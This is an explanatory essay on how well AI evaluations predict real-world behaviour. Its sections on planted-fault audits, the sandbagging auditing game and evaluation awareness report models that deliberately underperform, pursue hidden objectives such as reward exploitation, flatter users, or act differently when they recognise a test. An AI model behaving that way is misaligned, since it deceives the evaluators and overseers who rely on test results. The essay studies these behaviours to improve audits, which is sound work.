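| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 tasks | 20 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

Opus and Gemini have similar averages, but a bank could give six of these tasks to Opus with some confidence and none to Gemini. The sample is small, and zero out of 25 is compatible with a true share of up to about 11%. GPT-6.1 Sol also helped to grade the attempts, including its own, although Opus agreed with 97.8% of the verdicts on whether an attempt fully passed.

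Repeated runs can also show that a mistake isn't random. One task was to divide $40,000 among three partners. Opus and Sol each got it right in all eight attempts, while Gemini failed in all eight and Grok in seven. All 15 failures produced the same three wrong payments, apparently because the agents had left out a $275 bill that someone still owed the partnership. Retrying wouldn't help with such an error, but a bank could add a test for it.

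### Task length at 50% and 80% success

The required success rate also changes how capable a model seems. METR calculates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, at success rates of 50% and 80%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's horizon at 50% success was 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, a record at the time. At 80% success, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

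METR obtains both figures from one curve. With the task length t in minutes, the curve for Opus 4.5 has roughly the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/289)ᵇ),

which gives 50% at 289 minutes. For it to give 80% at 27 minutes, b must be about 0.58. The success rate is then 71% for one-hour tasks and 43% for eight-hour tasks. Continuing the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but an extrapolation that long deserves little trust.

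The curve assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, so the choice of tasks affects the result. METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and revised many of the old ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon then rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon rose only from 289 to 320 minutes, well inside its original 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

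Neither horizon measures consistency on a single task, which only repeated runs can show.

### The software around the model

A language model acts through a harness, or scaffold, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and stores what it has done. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, shows how much this software can matter. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort:

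| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. At the same effort level, changing the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

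The Standard column also contains an irregularity of the kind Avrin describes. Interpolating between the scores for no reasoning and medium effort gives about 37% for low effort, but the actual score was 17.5%. ARC Prize reports one score per setting without a margin of error, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

OpenAI had found a similar harness effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes,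 so these scores don't show how much each contributed. The company has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that the harness affects scores.

The choice of scaffold can also change how far one model outscores another. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal scaffold and about 35% with a more elaborate one called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had used R2E-Gym in training, solved 31.4% with the minimal scaffold and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Switching from the minimal scaffold to R2E-Gym therefore reduced Devstral-2's lead from 32 points to less than one.

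The effect isn't always large. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old evaluation software and its new one. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes were well within the margins of error, although a closer comparison of task scores showed that o3 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the old software.

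A common harness is useful for comparing models, and a harness built for one model shows more of what that model can do. Singapore AISI's advice to test the complete system still applies when predicting results in a particular product.

### Planned variation of conditions

To compare competitors fairly, Avrin wants evaluators to set limits on the conditions that they believe affect performance. To find out where a single system fails, evaluators need to vary those conditions on purpose. Suppose that they test a weeding robot's camera on 200 plants in each of four conditions, and it recognises these shares:

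| | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Dry leaves | 92% | 90% |
| Wet leaves | 89% | 58% |

Compared with dry leaves under cloud, sun alone lowers the score by 2 points and wetness alone lowers it by 3. A tester who changed only one factor at a time would expect 87% for wet leaves in the sun. The actual figure is 29 points lower, perhaps because wet leaves reflect sunlight into the camera. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on another. Astra's results also contain an interaction, since changing the reasoning effort moves its score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter.

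Once evaluators have found the combination of sunlight and wetness that the robot handles badly, they can test more sun angles and degrees of wetness around it to find where performance starts to drop. They need enough repeats to distinguish a real drop from noise. With 200 plants in each condition, the small losses from sun or wetness alone could be chance, but the large loss from both together could not. The developer can use the results to fix the problem, and the farmer can keep the robot out of wet fields on sunny mornings until it is fixed.

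An experiment shows the effects only of the factors that someone chose to vary. If the lens was clean in all four conditions, the results don't show how mud on it would change the output. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their tests, which didn't include database migrations, new versions of a tool or changes in the layout of documents. The high scores for coping with new formats therefore apply only to the format changes they made. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score looked like an inability to learn the games until OpenAI varied a neglected factor, the model's memory.

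Testing on randomly chosen occasions of real use gives some protection against unlisted factors, because they then appear as often as they do in practice, but it doesn't identify them. If the lens is muddy on one day in fifty, a random sample of 100 days will include about two with a muddy lens. Those days would lower the average slightly, but the testers wouldn't know why.

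## Experiments on hidden faults and on systems that recognise a test

When a test finds no fault, either the system has none or the test missed one. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by planting a fault. One team trains a fault into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. The experimenters can also give the searchers different levels of access and measure how much each level helps.

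### Detection rates and false alarms

Such an experiment should measure both the share of faulty models that the auditors catch and the share of sound models that they wrongly flag. Suppose that auditors catch 60% of faulty models and flag 20% of sound ones, and that 50 of the next 1,000 models have a fault. The auditors will flag 30 faulty models and 190 sound ones, so only 14% of the flagged models will have a fault. They will clear 780 models, of which 20 will be faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to 2.6%. This is useful but far from proof that a model is sound.

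The second figure can be measured only if the experiment includes sound models, and some of the best-known studies include none. In an audit that Anthropic published in 2025, teams of people searched one model for a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way training rewards a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh as many times as needed.

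### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or secretly favouring one country's interests. They trained each behaviour into a language model using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and combined each method with each of two kinds of training against confessing, producing 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

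With nothing but a chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Some additional tools helped and others did harm:

| Tool added to the chat window | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | black-box | 58.0% |
| Automated generation of the user's messages | black-box | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling (supplying the start of an answer) | black-box | 51.6% |
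| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

In the three automated tools, a second model writes many varied prompts and returns all the outputs. The tools need more control over the input format than ordinary chat products give users. Without the automation, the same three techniques did no better than the chat window, partly because the agent didn't use them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

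The best tool depended on the fault. One model was sceptical of laws on AI. In one version of it, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with the chat window alone, 14 with a white-box tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with automated text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but generating the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

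The way a fault was trained into a model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Quoting a single detection rate for a tool therefore means assuming something about where the faults came from.

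Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Because all 56 models had a planted fault, the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model with none planted.

### Five models, two of which underperformed on purpose

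The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did include sound models in a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored at least ten percentage points higher on some tasks when given a secret cue, which proved that they had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to attract suspicion.

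A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using white-box probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. To be right about a model, it had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a sound model at most 50%:

| Model | True state | Probability without training access | Probability with training access |
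|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, Oak, but also accused all three sound models. It cleared only the other sandbagger, writing "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The verdict on Oak was correct partly by mistake, because the team was most suspicious of a task on which Oak was not sandbagging. With training access, the team was right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about the other three models.

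Two correct verdicts out of five is below the average of 2.5 from tossing a coin, but a coin would get two or fewer right half of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, can't support an estimate of detection rates. The team's mistakes are more informative than its score. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 instead of 11, and its reasoning looked like an ordinary mistake by a weaker model. Reading more transcripts of this kind wouldn't have helped, as expected from the theorems on indistinguishable systems.

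Training helped because it changed the model. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the task that Oak was failing, but Taylor and colleagues think it would have caught Oak there. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Training on a different task, or training the model not to refuse, didn't restore performance.

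Removing underperformance is therefore easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers briefly train a model on the test tasks before measuring its dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Testers who have only black-box access can't do this training.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, one advantage of black-box audits is that their results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the system treats a test like any other request. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could break this condition. Reports about it often mix three claims: that a model recognises a test, that it says so in its reasoning or answer, and that it behaves differently as a result.

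A short calculation shows how the claims fit together. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate b when it doesn't think it is in a test and at a lower rate c when it does. It recognises a share r of the tests, and mistakes a share r′ of real requests for tests. The rate in use is then higher than the rate in the test by

(r − r′) × (b − c).

With b = 4%, c = 1%, r = 30% and r′ = 0, evaluators measure 3.1% while users experience 4%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1.3%. The gap disappears if recognition has no effect on behaviour, or if the model suspects a test equally often in real use. The formula doesn't include how often the model says it is in a test, so such statements matter to evaluators only as a way of estimating r.

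### Statements about being tested

Evaluators most often measure awareness by having another language model search the reasoning text for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This gives a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by UK AISI of two Anthropic models:

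| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who had only the second row would conclude that awareness had fallen by four fifths. The first row also has a weakness, because the question may prompt a thought that the model didn't have during the task.

Remarks about testing can become more or less common during training, depending on how clear a remark has to be before it counts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, scored 3,000 outputs at each training stage of Olmo3-32B, an open model. The share with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. But most of these signs were "weak or ambiguous", and the share with explicit awareness or strategic adaptation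 fell from 0.53% to 0.13%.

OpenAI had a related difficulty with an experimental model. By the end of a capabilities-focused stage of reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning about its situation had become so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model believed it was being tested.

### Readings from inside the model

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include internal measurements as well as counts of remarks. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal analysis found signs of awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Counted by turns of conversation, the figures are lower:

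| Signs of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated in the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would find awareness in 1.1% of turns, while the internal readings suggest 6.8%. But the internal readings clearly registered awareness in only three of every eleven turns in which the model stated it. If they miss unstated awareness equally often and give no false positives, the true share is about 25%.

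Anthropic's summaries for later models give fewer figures. It found "concerning hints" of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. It describes the rates of awareness in Mythos 5 as significant, adding that the model does not always verbalise it, and found significantly more stated awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead tracks "verbalized metagaming", or reasoning about how a grader will score or reward the output. A model can do that in real use too, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't form a single series.

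An internal reading usually comes from a probe that measures one direction in the model's activations. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open models and measured how well they separated benchmark questions from real users' messages. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user message, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model's probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of test awareness, and the probe's reading hardly predicted which outputs did.

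A probe like this may not detect awareness of being tested at all. Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in topic, length and style, and a model can represent those differences without representing that it is being tested. To validate a probe, researchers need to know whether the model represented each prompt as a test.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to obtain that knowledge by planting it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed that it was in an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then varied what the system prompt said about the situation:

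| Prompts | No statement | "This is an evaluation" | "This is not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The sign therefore depends on what the model's input says about its situation as well as on the format of the question. Without such a statement, the model classified more of the real messages as tests than of the harmful requests in HarmBench. This would make r − r′ negative in the formula above, so recognition wouldn't inflate the result of that safety test. However, this is one specially trained model, and some of the real messages may have been tests, because some people write to public chatbots to test them.

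Donnelly and colleagues used the sign as a label to test three families of internal methods, none of which were given the sign's meaning. They chose the best version of each after seeing the results, which favours the methods. Even so, the median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for a method that translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary, and 0.63 for a second model that answers questions about activations. On one of the four sets, all three were close to chance. If an internal method detects no awareness, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

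### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models that mention a test often behave better than models that don't, but this correlation can arise even if awareness has no effect on behaviour. Suppose that 200 test requests are outrageous and 800 are plausible. A model mentions a test in response to 60% of the outrageous requests and 5% of the plausible ones. It complies with 1% of the outrageous requests and 20% of the plausible ones, whether or not it mentions a test. It will then comply with about 6% of the requests where it mentions a test and 18% of the others, entirely because the first set contains a higher proportion of outrageous requests.

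Researchers can avoid this problem by changing whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the request the same. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how far models' own values bias their answers. Its experiment added a sentence before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. With this sentence added, almost all the models showed less measured bias and remarked on testing more often. So models do act differently when told they are being tested, but a subtle cue that they notice for themselves may have less effect. The added sentence could also have worked as a request to be careful.

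Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test. According to the results quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and effects elsewhere were limited. Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in misuse more readily in realistic conditions than in tests. But it also offered another explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises an attempt at misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect it in real use.

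Other experiments have produced conflicting results. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. One reason may be that "awareness" covers different beliefs. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability from remarks that the user is testing its limits. In Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind than with the second. A combined count of both kinds therefore can't predict whether a model will look safer or less safe than it is.

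Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would be unreliable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that the plausibility of the task affects this awareness more than the realism of the surrounding scenario. Evaluators may therefore reduce awareness more by making the request plausible than by adding realistic details such as email headers.

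### The dispute over audits from outside

In 2024, before most of these experiments, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators and writes the blog mathbabe, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She took the paper's five objections in turn:

| Casper and colleagues' objection | O'Neil's reply |
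|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so testers have to guess which ones matter | Her audits use all the historical data available and show how the system treated actual people |
| Testers can't examine components separately | True, but an audit should establish whether something is wrong, not where |
| A system may pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
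| Black-box explanations of decisions are unreliable | True, but so are almost all explanations of algorithms |
| The results give little help with repairs | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who did them would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil is right about the question she usually has to answer, which is whether a system already in use is harming a group of people. Suppose a lender's records show that its software approved 60% of 10,000 men and 55% of 10,000 women. The standard error of the difference is 0.7 percentage points, so the gap is far too large to be chance. The auditor would still have to check whether the applicants differed in relevant ways, but examining the model's weights wouldn't show whether they did. The decisions also affected the women regardless of how the software reached them.

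Her first reply depends on data that a black-box tester often lacks. Records of real decisions come from real use, so differences between testing and use cannot distort them. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no such records. Records also provide little evidence about rare failures. If a fault affects one decision in a million, there is only a 2% chance that 20,000 records contain an example.

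Casper and colleagues have the better case on those questions. They point out that gradients let an evaluator search systematically for inputs that make a model fail, and that several of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. The sandbagging study directly supports this last point, since the blue team caught Cedar sandbagging only after the team could train the model.

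The AuditBench results are less favourable to white-box tools. The five it tested raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models with stronger training against confessing. The black-box tools that automated the search did better overall. More access gives an auditor more options, but the auditor also needs methods that can use them.

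On the third objection, the two sides disagree about what an audit is for. If the inputs stay the same, a consistent record of fair decisions matters most to applicants. But if the lender enters a new market, a hidden dependence on gender could begin to affect decisions, and someone who had already found it could have warned the lender.

### Looking for a hidden dependence on gender

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes a bias test that changes how a model represents gender internally while leaving the text unchanged. A conventional bias test changes explicit signs of gender in the text, such as "he" and "she", and compares the decisions. It may miss bias when a model does not respond to those words but still infers gender from a job or a hobby.

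The auditor first runs the model on texts that differ in how strongly they suggest one gender, and from its activations calculates a steering vector v that points in the direction of that difference. The auditor then takes an application with no explicit signs of gender and replaces its activations h with

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv.

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far h already extends in that direction. The bracket removes whatever the model had inferred about gender, and λ, which runs from −1 to 1, adds a chosen amount back. A decision that should not depend on gender should hardly change as λ varies.

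Cyberey and colleagues applied this method to simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They consistently found that the models' decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where the conventional black-box test found little or no bias. They then changed the inputs in a different way and found bias that that test had missed. This makes the result more convincing, but it also shows that a better black-box test could have found the bias.

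Unlike an input test, adding a vector to the activations may put the model into a state that no real application would produce, and a changed decision would then affect nobody. The vector may also encode more than gender. If it includes an association with part-time work, a credit score could change because the model inferred a lower income. Cyberey and colleagues report that their method had little effect on other relevant variables and isolated the concept better than the conventional test did.

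### Errors in white-box evidence

Casper and colleagues suggest that internal evidence could show the absence of a problem. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, they argue, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics than any number of examples. In practice, an auditor only learns that the classifiers tried so far have failed, which doesn't prove that the information is absent. The answers of the model with the section sign depended on whether it believed it was in a test, yet none of the classifiers could reliably detect that belief.

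Probes also raise false alarms. In the sandbagging game, the deception probe correctly pointed to a sandbagger, but it also reacted to a sound model's habit of using double negatives. The blue team had no good way to calibrate the readings and gave them little weight, although relying on them would have led to somewhat better verdicts. Steering can also mislead. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator agent wasted time on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

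All these error rates come from artificial faults, and natural ones may behave differently. A fault that researchers add in a short burst of training tends to leave a small, readable trace in the activations, so white-box tools may find it more easily than one that developed gradually. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither had to reason about how to do it. A model that worked out such a strategy might reveal it in its reasoning text, or might adapt when evaluators tried to draw out its abilities. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that a fault triggered by a secret cue is easier to remove by training than one that arises from a model's own goals.

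Nobody yet knows which artificial faults most resemble those that future models will have. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing each auditing tool on models that acquired their faults in many ways, because a tool that works on only one kind of model can give false confidence.

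## Comparisons of test results with results in use

Planting a fault shows what a test can detect, but only data from real use can show whether test results hold in practice. A system may do worse in use than in testing because it receives different inputs, people use it in ways the testers didn't expect, its developer changes it, or the test left out a property that matters.

### An alarm for sepsis

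Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic record systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. AUC measures how well scores separate two groups, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The journalist Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

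Part of the disagreement was about the reference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition he considered imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that another possible cause is the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose doctors start antibiotics for 80 of 100 septic patients before the model raises an alarm. A model that gives everyone on antibiotics a high score will identify those 80, and a comparison with billing codes will count them as successes, even though the doctors learned nothing new from the alarms.

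Performance also varies by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies of this first version.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past records, and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues then studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had started using it. To compare them, they set each system's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

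| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

This time Epic's test was a good guide to the typical AUC, but not to how much the AUC varies between hospitals. The old version ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so easier patients can't explain the improvement.

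A model with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Of 1,000 patients in Oregon, 64 develop sepsis, and the model flags 38 of them along with about 109 others. Of 1,000 at MetroHealth, 18 develop it, and the model flags 11 of them along with about 43 others. MetroHealth has the higher AUC but a lower share of correct alarms, because sepsis is rarer there. Thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. If the Michigan hospital used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

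The table also leaves out patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching 42% of all cases.

### Screening photographs of the eye

Test results predicted performance well for ARDA, a program from Google and its sister company Verily that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. It has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues randomly selected 4,537 photographs from this screening, taken at 45 clinics, and had three eye specialists grade each one.

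For sight-threatening disease, ARDA had a sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it detects) of 95.9% and a specificity (the share of other eyes it clears) of 94.9%. Earlier studies in Thailand had found sensitivities of 90% to 95% and specificities of 95% to 98%. All 146 patients with the most advanced retinopathy received a referral. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%.

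The result probably carried over because the task changed so little. ARDA receives a still photograph, and its developers had trained it partly on images from Indian hospitals. It also rejects poor photographs, so the accuracy figures exclude these difficult inputs. It rejected 21% of all photographs, while the specialists considered only 13% ungradable. The clinics also refer patients whose photographs are rejected, so people with healthy eyes may travel to a hospital unnecessarily. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google or Verily, also left out photographs on which the specialists couldn't agree.

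Other programs for the same task have done much worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compares several in India, with sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.74%. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a program developed with hospital photographs of dilated eyes. When field workers going house to house photographed undilated eyes with a handheld camera, the program found only 63% of the cases that needed referral. The different photographs are the obvious explanation for the low figure, but the study didn't test the program on hospital photographs of the same people.

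### A chatbot update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that the company ran before release:

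| Check | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers about topics such as suicide |
| Hands-on sessions with experts | Whether the model's behaviour felt right |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage patterns |

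The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. No test before release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

The trial used real people with their own questions, so unrealistic inputs can't explain this failure. It measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial measured approval of a model that OpenAI had partly trained to win approval, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers were good for users.

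The length of the trial may also have mattered. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy praise for a business plan but regret relying on it after investing their savings.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give expert impressions more weight. It published no rates of sycophancy before or after the release, so outsiders can't calculate how large the gap was between test results and results in use. It also didn't say how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, which is needed to judge how much their unease should have counted.

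### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Evaluators often use question tests to judge whether a language model could help somebody misuse biology. Leading models outperform experts on several of these tests, which cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and general knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models actually help beginners do laboratory work.

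In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without human guidance on tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had no safety filters, and had done well on tests of protocols, virology and cloning.

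Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have finished.

The trial had too few successes to show whether the models helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast ratio of 27/12, or 2.25. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work is, but they may have been right about how much the models help. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

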